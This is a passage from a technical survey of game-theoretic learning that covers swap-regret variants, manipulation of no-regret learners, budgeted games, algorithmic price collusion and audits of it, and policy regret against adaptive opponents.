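| Rounds | Price | Buyer at value 1/4 | Buyer at value 1/2 | Seller's expected revenue |
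|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 0 | Buys | Buys | 0 |
| 601–800 | 1 | Buys | Buys | 200 |
| 801–1,200 | 1 | Does not buy | Buys | 200 |

The seller collects 400. (The printed proof has the low-value buyer stop at round 900 instead of 800, which would make the total 450.) Neither of the buyer's two algorithms has regret, because the buyer earns zero in total at both values and no single action would have earned more. Each algorithm has only two actions, so there is no swap regret either.

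The buyer's mistake is visible only when both values are considered together. In the last 400 rounds, the price was always 1, and the buyer bought when its value was 1/2 but refused when its value was 1/4. Refusing at both values would have saved it 1/2 in about half of those rounds, or 100 points in total, exactly the seller's gain over its best fixed strategy.

We therefore compare the buyer's whole *plans*, each of which assigns an action to every possible value. There are four plans here: always buy, never buy, buy only when the value is 1/4, and buy only when the value is 1/2. Economists call the learner's private information its *type*. With $N$ actions and $C$ types there are $N^C$ plans, so ten actions and ten types give ten billion. Games with sequential moves, such as poker, also have very large numbers of plans.

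Blum and Mansour's algorithm would protect a learner that treated every plan as a separate action, but it is impractical with so many actions. Running a low-swap-regret algorithm separately for each type takes much less computation and still gives some protection. Mansour and colleagues prove that the optimizer can then earn no more than it could if it saw the learner's type and could choose a different fixed strategy for each type. In the example, this cap is 450.

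### Several ways to count the same mistake

Swap regret over plans has no obvious definition when the learner randomizes, because different mixtures of plans can produce the same behavior. Suppose the buyer's value is either 1/4 or 1/2, and it buys with probability 1/2 at each value. It might be mixing "always buy" and "never buy" equally, or "buy only at 1/4" and "buy only at 1/2" equally. A rule that replaces "buy only at 1/4" with "never buy" changes nothing under the first description but changes half of the buyer's play under the second. A learner with a single type doesn't have this problem, because its probabilities can be split into pure actions in only one way.

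*Normal-form* swap regret requires the learner to state which mixture of plans it is using. *Linear* swap regret avoids having to choose a mixture by allowing only linear replacement rules. One such rule, "at a value of 1/2, do what you would do at 1/4", recovers all 100 points in the example.

Mansour and colleagues propose *polytope* swap regret, named after the geometric shape that the learner's possible probabilities form. After the game, one splits the learner's play in each round into plans in whatever way is best for the learner, and only then looks for the most profitable replacement rule:

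$$\text{PolySwapReg} = \min_{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_T}\; \max_{\pi}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_L(a_t, \pi(\rho_t)) - u_L(a_t, \rho_t) \,\big].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is a mixture of plans that matches the learner's probabilities in round $t$, and $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each plan. A learner has high polytope swap regret only if every way of splitting its play into plans leaves a profitable swap.

If the learner's polytope swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof is the same as for payoff tables, except that it groups rounds by the learner's plan instead of its action.

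Mansour and colleagues also proved that any non-manipulable algorithm must have low linear swap regret, but this is not sufficient. They used a computer search to find a game with two types and two actions in which the learner has zero linear swap regret, yet the optimizer earns 0.7575 per round indefinitely, slightly more than the Stackelberg value of 0.74. They conjectured that low polytope swap regret was both necessary and sufficient.

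### Profile swap regret

For a learner that knows which game it is playing, polytope swap regret turns out to be stricter than necessary. Take a learner with two equally likely types. At either type, buying earns it 1 if the optimizer plays A and loses it 1 if the optimizer plays B. Suppose 400 rounds go like this:

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | Buy only as type 1 |
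| 100 | A | Buy only as type 2 |
| 100 | B | Always buy |
| 100 | B | Never buy |

The polytope swap regret is 200. "Always buy" would have earned 1/2 more per round in the first two blocks, and "never buy" would have earned 1 more per round in the third. Yet each type bought in half of the A rounds and half of the B rounds. A learner that tossed a fair coin each round against an optimizer that mixed A and B equally would have produced the same averages, and it would have been best-responding. The optimizer's payoff depends only on these averages, so it gained nothing by varying its play.

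Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore define regret on the average record of play, which states how often each type took each action against each of the optimizer's moves. They split this record into groups. In group $k$, which has weight $\lambda_k$, the optimizer plays a mixed strategy $\alpha_k$ and the learner independently plays a mixed plan $\beta_k$. *Profile swap regret* is the learner's total shortfall under the split that makes it smallest:

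$$\text{ProfSwapReg} = T \cdot \min_{\lambda,\alpha,\beta}\; \sum_k \lambda_k \Big[ \max_{\beta} u_L(\alpha_k, \beta) - u_L(\alpha_k, \beta_k) \Big].$$

The groups need not correspond to actual stretches of the game. In the 400-round example, a single group is enough to give a profile swap regret of zero. In the seller's example, no split does better than the obvious one, so the regret stays at 100. In general, profile swap regret lies between linear and polytope swap regret, and all of these definitions agree in ordinary payoff-table games.

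A learner is non-manipulable exactly when its profile swap regret is low. If this regret vanishes on average, the record is close to a mixture of groups in which the learner best responds. The optimizer earns at most $V$ in each group, and therefore overall. If the regret does not vanish, the optimizer can produce some record outside the set of such mixtures. The separating-surface argument for payoff tables then gives payoffs with which an optimizer would profit.

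The conjecture of Mansour and colleagues still holds in one sense, for learners that see only their own payoffs. Suppose the four blocks above used four different moves, A1, A2, B1 and B2, where A1 and A2 give the learner identical payoffs and so do B1 and B2. The record now distinguishes the blocks, so regrouping can't hide the mistakes, and profile swap regret rises to 200. Some optimizer with these four moves could profit. A learner that sees only its own payoffs can't tell this game from the earlier one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a learner must keep polytope swap regret low to be protected in every game it might be in. Rubinstein and Zhao had already shown this for games with private information.

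In payoff-table games, two learners without swap regret always reach outcomes that a mediator could arrange (the correlated equilibria). When both players have private information, two learners without profile swap regret can settle on outcomes that no mediator could arrange. This cannot happen when only one player has private information.

### Following a moving target

Computing a learner's profile swap regret from a finished game is NP-hard, even approximately. A fast method would also give the Stackelberg value of games with private information, which Mansour and colleagues showed is NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. A learner can still keep its profile swap regret low without calculating it.

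Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for this. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues, gives a simpler one, built on a method that Andrey Bernstein and Nahum Shimkin published in 2015. *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability*, a tutorial chapter, sets out the steps. The learner gives itself a target in every round, consisting of an optimizer strategy and a best response to it, and keeps a running total $D$ of the targets so far minus what actually happened. $D$ starts at zero. Write $\alpha \otimes \beta$ for the record of one round in which the optimizer plays $\alpha$ and the learner plays $\beta$, and $\langle D, \alpha \otimes \beta \rangle$ for the sum of that record's entries weighted by those of $D$. In each round:

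1. The learner solves an imaginary zero-sum game. It picks a mixed plan $\beta$ to make $\langle D, \alpha \otimes \beta \rangle$ as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent picks $\alpha$ to make it as small as possible.
2. The learner plays its optimal plan $\beta_t$ from this game. Let $\alpha^*$ be the imaginary opponent's optimal strategy.
3. It computes a best response $\beta^*$ to $\alpha^*$ under its real payoffs. The pair $\alpha^* \otimes \beta^*$ is the round's target.
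4. It observes the optimizer's actual move $\alpha_t$ and updates the total:

$$D \;\leftarrow\; D + \alpha^* \otimes \beta^* - \alpha_t \otimes \beta_t .$$

The method works because a zero-sum game has a single value $v$, whichever side moves first. The learner's plan $\beta_t$ secures at least $v$ against any move, including the real one. The strategy $\alpha^*$ holds every plan to at most $v$, including $\beta^*$. Hence

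$$\langle D, \alpha_t \otimes \beta_t \rangle \;\ge\; v \;\ge\; \langle D, \alpha^* \otimes \beta^* \rangle ,$$

so the amount added to $D$ never points in the direction in which $D$ already points. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of $D$ then grows by at most the squared length of what is added. If no update is longer than 2, the length of $D$ after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, the average record is within 0.02 of the average target. Every target contains a best response, so the average target has no profile swap regret.

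The same algorithm achieves the best possible rate for linear swap regret, which is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ when a plan has $d$ coordinates. To reach this rate, the learner must first rescale the coordinates so that the set of plans is roughly round. The only earlier efficient method for general convex sets had regret of at least order $d^4\sqrt{T}$, which is a thousand times as large when $d = 10$, ignoring constants.

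In the tutorial's version, the learner records the payoffs that the optimizer's moves give it, but not the moves themselves. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this is enough if different optimizer strategies always give the learner different payoffs. In the game with A1 and A2, some different strategies give the learner the same payoffs, so it has to record the moves.

### Budgets

Advertisers usually bid from a fixed budget, so a purchase now rules out one later. This makes even ordinary no-regret learning impossible. Suppose a learner can afford 500 purchases in 1,000 rounds. Each purchase earns 1 in the first half and either 0 or 2 in the second, and the learner doesn't know which in advance. The benchmark is the best single mixed strategy, played until the money runs out. If later purchases earn 0, the best strategy is to buy in every round, which earns 500. If they earn 2, it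 is to buy with probability one half in each round, which earns 750.

A learner that makes $q$ purchases in the first half ends with $q$ points in the first case and at most $1{,}000 - q$ in the second. The best compromise is $q = 375$, which leaves it 125 points short in both cases. Making the game longer doesn't help, because the shortfall grows in proportion to the game's length.

Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, therefore drop the no-regret condition and look for two weaker guarantees. The first is a cap on the optimizer's earnings. This requires a new benchmark, because an optimizer with a budget may earn more by changing its strategy during the game, even against a learner that always best responds. Suppose the optimizer can spend an average of 1/2 per round. It earns 0.2 in a round where it spends 1/2, 1 where it spends 1, and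 nothing where it spends nothing. Spending 1/2 in every round therefore earns it 0.2 per round, while spending 1 for half the game and nothing for the rest earns it an average of 0.5 per round.

Two phases are always enough. The *budgeted Stackelberg value* is the most that the optimizer can earn per round by committing to a strategy $\alpha_1$ for a share $q$ of the game and $\alpha_2$ for the remainder:

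$$V_{\text{budget}} = \max\; q\,u_O(\alpha_1, \beta_1) + (1-q)\,u_O(\alpha_2, \beta_2).$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the learner's best responses among those that stay within its per-round budget, and the optimizer's total spending must stay within the optimizer's budget. If only the learner has a budget, a single phase is enough.

Fikioris and colleagues construct an efficient algorithm that never overspends and limits every optimizer's total payoff to $V_{\text{budget}}\,T + O(\sqrt{T})$. The factors hidden in the $O(\sqrt{T})$ term grow as the numbers of actions increase and as the budgets shrink. Their second guarantee covers optimizers that do not adapt. If the optimizer plays one fixed mixed strategy in each of a few intervals, the learner's regret in every interval is of order $\sqrt{T}$, even though the learner does not know when the intervals begin. This guarantee rules out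 a learner that protects itself only by reducing the optimizer's payoffs.

The second guarantee does not imply the first, even without budgets. A standard gradient method has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on every interval. But in one game with three actions per player, an optimizer earns about 1/2 per round against it, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

In each round, the algorithm of Fikioris and colleagues draws a random forecast of what every action will earn and cost, then plays the best affordable response. If its spending is ahead of schedule, it instead takes an action that costs nothing. To cap the optimizer's earnings, the forecasts must be right on average over the rounds in which the learner gave the same response, which is another form of the familiar sorting of rounds. But the best affordable response is usually a mixture of two actions whose proportions can vary continuously,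 so the learner may never give exactly the same response twice. The algorithm therefore tracks the forecast error as a function of those proportions.

Accurate forecasts in this sense do not guarantee low regret when the learner has a budget. Two wrong forecasts can lead to the same cautious response and cancel out, so the learner never discovers a better action that it could afford on average. The algorithm therefore also tracks errors in the forecast costs, giving them more weight when extra money would be worth more.

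### Two learners who toss separate coins

Collina and colleagues consider a marketplace where many sellers use pricing algorithms and its owner can plan against all of them. If the sellers could share private random numbers, they could act as one learner, and the two-player theory would apply. Competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

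Without shared randomness, low swap regret for each learner does not protect the group. Suppose there are two learners. In every round the optimizer and both learners choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's algorithm, so neither has swap regret in the long run. They receive the same feedback, so they always play 1 with the same probability $p$, but each makes its own random draw. They differ with probability

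$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac12 - 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2 .$$

The optimizer wants to keep $p$ at 1/2, and can do so by alternating between 0 and 1. Neither action ever gets more than one round ahead, and the optimizer averages almost exactly 1/2.

No fixed strategy does as well as alternating. If the optimizer favours one action, both learners move towards it and agree more often. Even a fair coin earns the optimizer less, about 0.48 per round averaged over the whole game. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of 0s and 1s typically differ by about 100. The learning rate for a game of this length is about 0.01, so that difference is enough to move $p$ from 0.5 to roughly 0.62, and the learners then disagree only 47% of the time. In longer games the typical difference grows like $\sqrt{T}$ while the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the effect does not fade. Alternating therefore keeps a small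 advantage however long the game lasts, which makes the two learners jointly manipulable.

The alternating optimizer still earns well below the Stackelberg value. If the optimizer instead chose each action by a fair coin flip, any pair of actions would be a best response for the learners. If ties were then broken in the optimizer's favor, the learners would always choose different actions, and the optimizer would earn 1 per round.

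Separate randomization also prevents the use of Blackwell's theorem, on which the single-learner algorithms rely. Suppose that two learners each earn 1 if both of them match the optimizer's action, and 0 otherwise. If they knew the optimizer's mixed strategy, they could both play its more likely action and earn at least 1/2 on average. By Blackwell's theorem, a single learner controlling both moves could secure the same average without that knowledge. Two learners who randomize independently cannot, because an optimizer that sees their probabilities before it moves can hold each learner's expected payoff to at most 1/4 in every round.

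### A Nash equilibrium in every round

Collina and colleagues nevertheless found algorithms that give each learner low swap regret and make the group non-manipulable. The algorithms keep play close to the set of outcomes in which the optimizer plays a fixed strategy and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, together with all mixtures of those outcomes. No learner can gain by swapping an action in such an equilibrium, so staying close to the set keeps every learner's swap regret low.

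The procedure resembles the one for a single learner with private information, except that all the learners keep the same running total $U$ of outcomes minus targets, which they can compute from the optimizer's public moves. In each round they consider an auxiliary game in which they have their real payoffs and an imaginary optimizer earns more the further the outcome points in the direction of $U$. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is also the round's target, and each learner plays its own part in it. If there are several equilibria, they choose one by an agreed rule.

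Since the imaginary optimizer is best responding, no real move can point further along $U$ than the target does. The total therefore grows slowly, and after $T$ rounds the average outcome is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target set, or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. A further modification uses an initial phase in which the optimizer signals which equilibrium it wants by how often it plays one of its actions. The optimizer can then reach its favourite outcome in the set with a fixed strategy, so it has no reason to vary its play.

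The optimizer does not necessarily earn less as a result. In the two-coin example, the modified algorithms would let it earn nearly 1 per round with a fixed strategy, about twice what it earned before by alternating. The learners lose nothing, since each still matches a fair coin half the time. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability mainly because it makes the optimizer's behaviour simple to reason about, which matters to sellers who don't know exactly how the marketplace owner makes its money.

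The joint guarantee holds only if all the learners follow the protocol. To guard against defectors, they can occasionally play a random action and compare their payoffs with those expected under the protocol. A learner that finds too large a discrepancy switches to a version of Blum and Mansour's algorithm for the rest of the game. This keeps its own swap regret low, but the group is no longer protected.

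Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round is practical only in small games, but Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this computational difficulty. Their proof starts with any two-player game whose equilibrium someone wants to find, and has two learners play it repeatedly. It then adds an optimizer whose moves do not affect the learners. For each action of each learner, the optimizer has a move whose payoff equals what that learner would gain by switching to that action. It also has a move whose payoff is always 0.

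If the learners' current mixed strategies are not an equilibrium, at least one learner could gain by switching, and the optimizer collects that gain. In matching pennies with a prize of 1, suppose the first learner wants to match and plays heads 60% of the time, while the second wants to differ and plays heads half the time. The second learner would win 60% of the time by always playing tails, up from 50%, so the optimizer chooses the move that corresponds to this switch and earns the difference, 0.1.

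If the optimizer plays a fixed strategy here, its average payoff consists of the gains that the learners would have made by switching to a single action throughout. No-regret learners leave no such gains in the long run, so a fixed strategy earns the optimizer nothing lasting. If the learners are also jointly non-manipulable, the optimizer's average payoff from any sequence of moves must fall towards zero. Once that payoff is below $\varepsilon$, the learners' strategies in a randomly chosen round form an equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/2. If such learners ran fast and needed only a moderate number of rounds, they would therefore give a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player game, contradicting a standard assumption of complexity theory.

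The theorem applies to methods that must work in every game. In single-item auctions, bidders jointly limit the seller's revenue when they learn how often to make each bid, and none of them has to compute an equilibrium.

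## What resistance costs the learner

Low swap regret limits what the optimizer can earn, but a learner choosing an algorithm cares about its own payoff, and the optimizer can gain without the learner losing. In the Top/Bottom game, the optimizer earns up to 0.9 per round while the exploited learner ends with a total of about 0, which resisting would barely change.

### Gain and loss

The optimizer can earn its Stackelberg value in that game by mixing the rows equally, which leaves the learner with 0, or by always playing Top, which leaves it with 0.1. Exploitation therefore lowers the learner's payoff by at most 0.1 per round.

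The learner can't lose much here because it has little to lose. In the long run, any no-regret learner earns at least

$$F = \min_{\alpha} \max_{b}\, u_L(\alpha, b)$$

per round, since some single action always earns that much against the optimizer's average play. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who introduced menus, point out that no algorithm can guarantee more than this floor, because a hostile optimizer can play the minimizing $\alpha$ forever. In the Top/Bottom game the floor is 0.

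A learner can lose a lot when the optimizer's best fixed strategy would have left it well above the floor. Take the contract with three levels of effort, where the principal pays a 2/3 share for half the game and then nothing. Suppose that every round of full effort also brings the principal an extra 0.05, which makes a steady 2/3 share its best fixed contract. Over 1,200 rounds, the totals against a mean-based agent are roughly these:

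| Principal's plan | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 2/3 throughout | 460 | 200 |
| Pay 2/3 for 600 rounds, then nothing | 530 | 0 |

The principal gains 70 points and the agent loses 200. In the contract with four levels of effort, however, the agent earned more when the principal exploited it. Using an algorithm with no swap regret therefore helps the agent in the first contract but hurts it in the second. A learner that doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs can't tell which of these contracts it faces.

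### Comparing algorithms across all optimizers

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms in a way that allows for this ignorance. The learner knows its own payoffs and commits to an algorithm. The optimizer then chooses its best plan against that algorithm, breaking ties in the learner's favor. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner earns at least as much with it whatever the optimizer's payoffs are, and gains a lasting advantage for some of those payoffs. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

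They prove that every algorithm in the Follow-the-Regularized-Leader family, including Hedge, is dominated in a game with two optimizer actions and three learner actions. The learner's payoffs come from the three-level contract:

| Learner's effort | Optimizer pays nothing | Optimizer hands over the full value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Full | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The optimizer can use the plan from that contract, paying two thirds of the time in the first half of the game and nothing in the second. The learner finishes at its floor of 0 but has a swap regret of 1/12 per round, because it would have saved that much by making no effort in the second half.

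This combination of a floor payoff and lasting swap regret makes the algorithm improvable. In this game, the menu of these algorithms has finitely many corners, and at least one of them leaves the learner at its floor and lies outside the no-swap-regret menu. A designer can build a new algorithm whose menu lacks that corner but keeps all the others. Optimizers that preferred another corner still choose it, while those that preferred the missing one must choose something else. Their new choice can't be worse for the learner, which was already at its floor, and against some optimizers the learner does better.

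The argument works only if the menu has finitely many corners, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues had to prove separately that it does in this case. They conjecture that the same test works for every no-regret algorithm, so that such an algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when the outcomes that leave the learner at its floor are the same on its menu as on the no-swap-regret menu.

Algorithms with no swap regret pass this test in every game because adding an outcome to a menu always hurts the learner against some optimizer. Take an optimizer that prefers the new outcome to everything on the old menu, and gradually adjust its payoffs to resemble the learner's. With either menu, it eventually switches to the outcome that the learner likes best. But at some stage of the adjustment, it still chooses an outcome from the larger menu that is worse for the learner than the one it would choose from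 the smaller menu. Every other menu contains some outcome that the no-swap-regret menu lacks, so no algorithm can dominate one with no swap regret.

No-swap-regret algorithms aren't necessarily the best choice, because infinitely many others are also Pareto-optimal. The algorithm that dominates Hedge often still has swap regret. A designer can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add any outcomes that leave the learner with no regret and a payoff above its floor. In the four-level contract, for example, the agent could add the outcome in which it earns 90 points over 1,000 rounds. A principal with the payoffs in that example would choose it, and the algorithm would remain Pareto-optimal.

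Pareto-optimality is also a weak requirement. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner can satisfy it by always playing its part of the outcome that gives it the highest payoff. In the Top/Bottom game, this means always playing Mid, which gives the learner its highest payoff if the optimizer plays Bottom but −1 per round if the optimizer plays Top.

### Leaving no-swap-regret play

The case against no-swap-regret algorithms is stronger when the opponent uses one too. Brown and colleagues consider two players who each announce an algorithm before a long game, and ask when neither would want to switch. If both choose no-swap-regret algorithms, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. But either player could instead play a fixed strategy and get its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn against such an opponent. So neither player wants to switch only if the correlated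 equilibrium gives both their Stackelberg values.

An inspection game shows how this fails. The inspector picks the row and earns the first number.

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Ignore** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

If both players learn without swap regret, the inspector ends up inspecting half the time and the worker cheating half the time. The inspector averages a payoff of 1.5 and the worker 0. If the inspector instead commits to inspecting in slightly more than half the rounds, the worker learns to comply and the inspector averages nearly 2.5. The worker can likewise teach a learning inspector not to inspect by cheating in slightly less than half the rounds, and average almost 1/2.

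A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of single actions from which neither player wants to depart. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without one, at least one player can do lastingly better by abandoning no-swap-regret play. "Almost every" means that the result holds with probability 1 after a small random change to the payoffs. The main exceptions are zero-sum games, where the Stackelberg value equals what the player would earn at equilibrium.

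A player needs to know something about the game to find its Stackelberg strategy, but it can sometimes gain just by settling for a weaker guarantee. In the following game from Brown and colleagues, the column player has no swap regret:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the row player also has no swap regret, it earns 0. If it has only low ordinary regret, it never earns less than 0 in the long run and can earn up to 1. It earns 1 only when play divides equally between two patterns. In the first, the row player mixes High and Low in a ratio of two to one and the column player plays Right. In the second, the row player mixes Middle and Low in the same ratio and the column player plays Centre. The row player earns 5/3 in the first pattern and 1/3 in the second, for an average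 of 1, and no single action would have averaged more.

The row player's swap regret is 1/3 per round, because whenever it played Middle against Centre, Low would have earned more. But those apparent mistakes keep the column player on Centre in half of the rounds; otherwise, the row player's regret for not always playing High would be too large. The column player averages 4/3, down from 2. Brown and colleagues show only that some pair of algorithms reaches this outcome, so a row player that simply switches to Hedge cannot count on it.

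### Slow learning in short games

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, tested what happens when ordinary learners meet. They ran Hedge and Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm against each other in auctions and in two classic games. In the auctions, the item was worth 1 to each bidder and bids rose in steps of 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more, although both players do better if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Each simulation lasted 1,000 rounds, and all learners used a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives a player's average payoff per round, taking the first player in the Battle of the Sexes:

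| Game | Hedge against Hedge | No-swap against Hedge | Hedge against no-swap | No-swap against no-swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Second-price auction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the no-swap-regret algorithm is the worse choice in many games. Their results for the second-price auction and the Battle of the Sexes support this, but in the first-price auction the no-swap-regret bidder earned more against either opponent.

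They attribute the differences to learning speed. Blum and Mansour's algorithm divides each round's feedback among its copies, so with $N$ actions it initially learns about $N$ times more slowly. In the Battle of the Sexes, Hedge settles on its preferred action while the slower learner is still choosing almost at random, and the slower learner then adapts to Hedge's choice. In the second-price auction, Hedge learns sooner to bid the item's full value, after which its opponent can't profit.

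To compensate, Xu and colleagues raised the no-swap-regret algorithm's learning rate from $\varepsilon$ to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. In the Battle of the Sexes, the gap almost disappeared, with every average between 0.52 and 0.56. In the auctions, where $N$ is 20, this overcorrected. The no-swap-regret bidder had a learning rate of 0.88 and Hedge had 0.1, so the no-swap-regret bidder learned faster. When the two met in the second-price auction, it earned 0.16 and Hedge earned 0.03.

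These experiments show that slow learning can hurt a learner well before it gets any useful protection, but they provide little evidence about the value of low swap regret itself. With two actions, low regret and low swap regret are the same guarantee, so the difference in the Battle of the Sexes could only have come from learning speed. With 20 bids and 1,000 rounds, the usual bound for Blum and Mansour's algorithm still allows an average swap regret of 0.49, nearly half the item's value.

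Xu and colleagues also searched random games for differences that remain after the correction. They found none above 0.1 per round in games with two to five actions per player. With seven actions, they found one game where the no-swap-regret algorithm earned 0.1 more than Hedge against a Hedge opponent and another where it earned 0.1 less. They could not rule out that learning speed explains these cases too.

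### High prices without threats

In a market, the cost of a learner's resistance can fall on customers. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a no-swap-regret seller and a profit-maximizing rival can keep prices high without threats. Economists have usually assumed that sellers can do this only by threatening to punish a rival that undercuts them, unless someone is failing to maximize profit.

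Two sellers offer the same good, which costs nothing to make. In every round, a buyer purchases from the cheaper seller if the price is at most 1. If the sellers set their prices once and simultaneously, competition drives the price almost to 0. Now suppose one seller is a no-regret learner and the other draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A learner that charges $p$ sells with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it settles on a price of 1/2. The learner then earns an average of 1/4 per round, the rival earns 1/8, and the buyer pays 0.375.

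The rival can do better with a different mixture. Let it charge at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e$ and 1, where $e \approx 2.718$. This includes charging the full price of 1 in about 37% of rounds. The learner now earns

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{ep} = \frac{1}{e}$$

at any price in that range, because a lower price wins more sales but brings in proportionally less on each. The rival can make the highest price slightly more attractive by charging 1 a little more often. The learner then charges just under 1 and sells whenever the rival charges 1. The rival makes the other sales at lower prices and also averages $1/e$, or about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same average numerically for games with up to 200 price levels.

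The rival never reacts to the learner, so it cannot be making threats. Neither seller has a reason to change its algorithm, because the rival already earns its Stackelberg value, the most it can get from a no-swap-regret learner, and the learner is best responding to a fixed mixture. If the rival adopted a no-swap-regret algorithm too, prices would fall to the competitive level and both sellers would earn almost nothing. Prices in this market would also fall if both sellers used mean-based no-regret algorithms such as Hedge.

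Prices can be high even if the rival does not find the ideal mixture. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the rival earns an average of $c$ against any no-regret learner, the learner earns at least about $c^2/8$. To average $c$, the rival must charge at least $c/2$ in a sizeable share of rounds, and the learner could have won many of those sales by charging $c/2$ itself. Similar results hold when some buyers choose the more expensive seller, as long as demand responds strongly enough to price.

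### Auditing sellers by swap regret

Hartline reviews a proposal, developed with colleagues in 2024 and 2025, to regulate pricing algorithms by their swap regret. A seller would count as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. Any seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and a regulator can check it from sales data without reading the seller's code. A seller may still vary its prices using private information about demand.

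The regulator sees what a seller earned at the price it charged, but has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The test therefore relies on the seller trying every price occasionally. With $k$ price levels up to a maximum of $\bar p$, each tried with probability at least $q$, the number of rounds needed is of order

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{q\,r}\right)^2 \ln\frac{k}{\delta} .$$

The test then passes sellers with average swap regret at most $r$ and fails those above $2r$, with error probability at most $\delta$. Halving the permitted regret takes four times as much data, and so does halving how often the seller tries its rarest price.

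A regulator rarely knows a seller's costs, so the test uses whichever cost makes the seller's regret smallest. As a result, it can miss high prices. In a simulation of Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, the market settled on prices that would have been competitive if the sellers' costs had been higher, and the test did not flag them.

In the market with the randomizing rival, the audit would fail the rival and pass the learner, although the learner charges more. Because the learner always charges nearly 1, the rival could have earned nearly 1 per round by charging slightly less. It averaged 0.37, so its regret is about 0.63. Hartline accepts this result. An auditor cannot tell a seller that sets high prices strategically from one that does so out of ignorance, and he calls both non-competitive without deciding whether either is colluding. The proposal therefore protects buyers only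 if it covers every seller. If the regulator required low swap regret only of the first seller, the second would have a strong incentive to use the mixture above.

### When the opponent would have reacted

The rival could not have earned the 0.63 measured by its regret, because the learner would have lowered its price in response if the rival had undercut it in every round. All versions of regret and swap regret include such gains because they hold the opponent's moves fixed.

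In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and average 0.6 each. Their ordinary regret still grows in proportion to the length of the game, because defecting against an opponent who cooperated in every round would have scored higher. Two players who keep their ordinary regret low end up defecting and average 0.2 each.

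*Policy regret* compares the learner with an alternative strategy, using the moves the opponent would have made in response to that strategy instead of its recorded moves. Earlier versions had strong restrictions. In 2012, Arora and colleagues assumed an environment that responds only to the learner's last few actions, but in a repeated game one early move can affect everything that follows. A 2018 version for games compared the learner only with constant actions and assumed that recent moves have little effect on the opponent's play. Martin Zinkevich's response regret, from 2005, allowed strategies that depend on the entire history, but storing such a strategy takes memory that grows exponentially with the length of the game.

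Liu and colleagues propose *repeated policy regret*. Let $\sigma$ be the learner's strategy, $\rho$ the opponent's, and $U(\sigma, \rho)$ the learner's expected total payoff when both respond to the history of play. Then

$$\text{RPReg} = \max_{\sigma'}\, U(\sigma', \rho) - U(\sigma, \rho),$$

where the alternative $\sigma'$ may react to the opponent and change over time. The opponent's rule for responding stays fixed, but its moves do not. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, because a player who defected would soon face defection.

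No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. Suppose the learner has two possible first moves, and the opponent rewards it forever if it makes one and punishes it forever if it makes the other. A learner that doesn't know which move is rewarded may choose the wrong one, and it can't recover the loss later. Liu and colleagues therefore require both the opponent and the alternative strategy to have limited memory, and they limit how much the alternative can change during the game.

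Even then, finding a good strategy is a difficult optimization problem, because changing one response alters the probability of every later history. Liu and colleagues give three algorithms. The first assumes access to a solver for such problems, the second minimizes a simpler approximation to the regret, and the third works when opponents change their strategies slowly. If all players can use these methods, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game in which no player gains by deviating, whatever has happened so far. In experiments, minimizing the new regret led to more cooperation in games such as Stag Hunt, where two players earn most by hunting together but each can earn a smaller, guaranteed amount alone.

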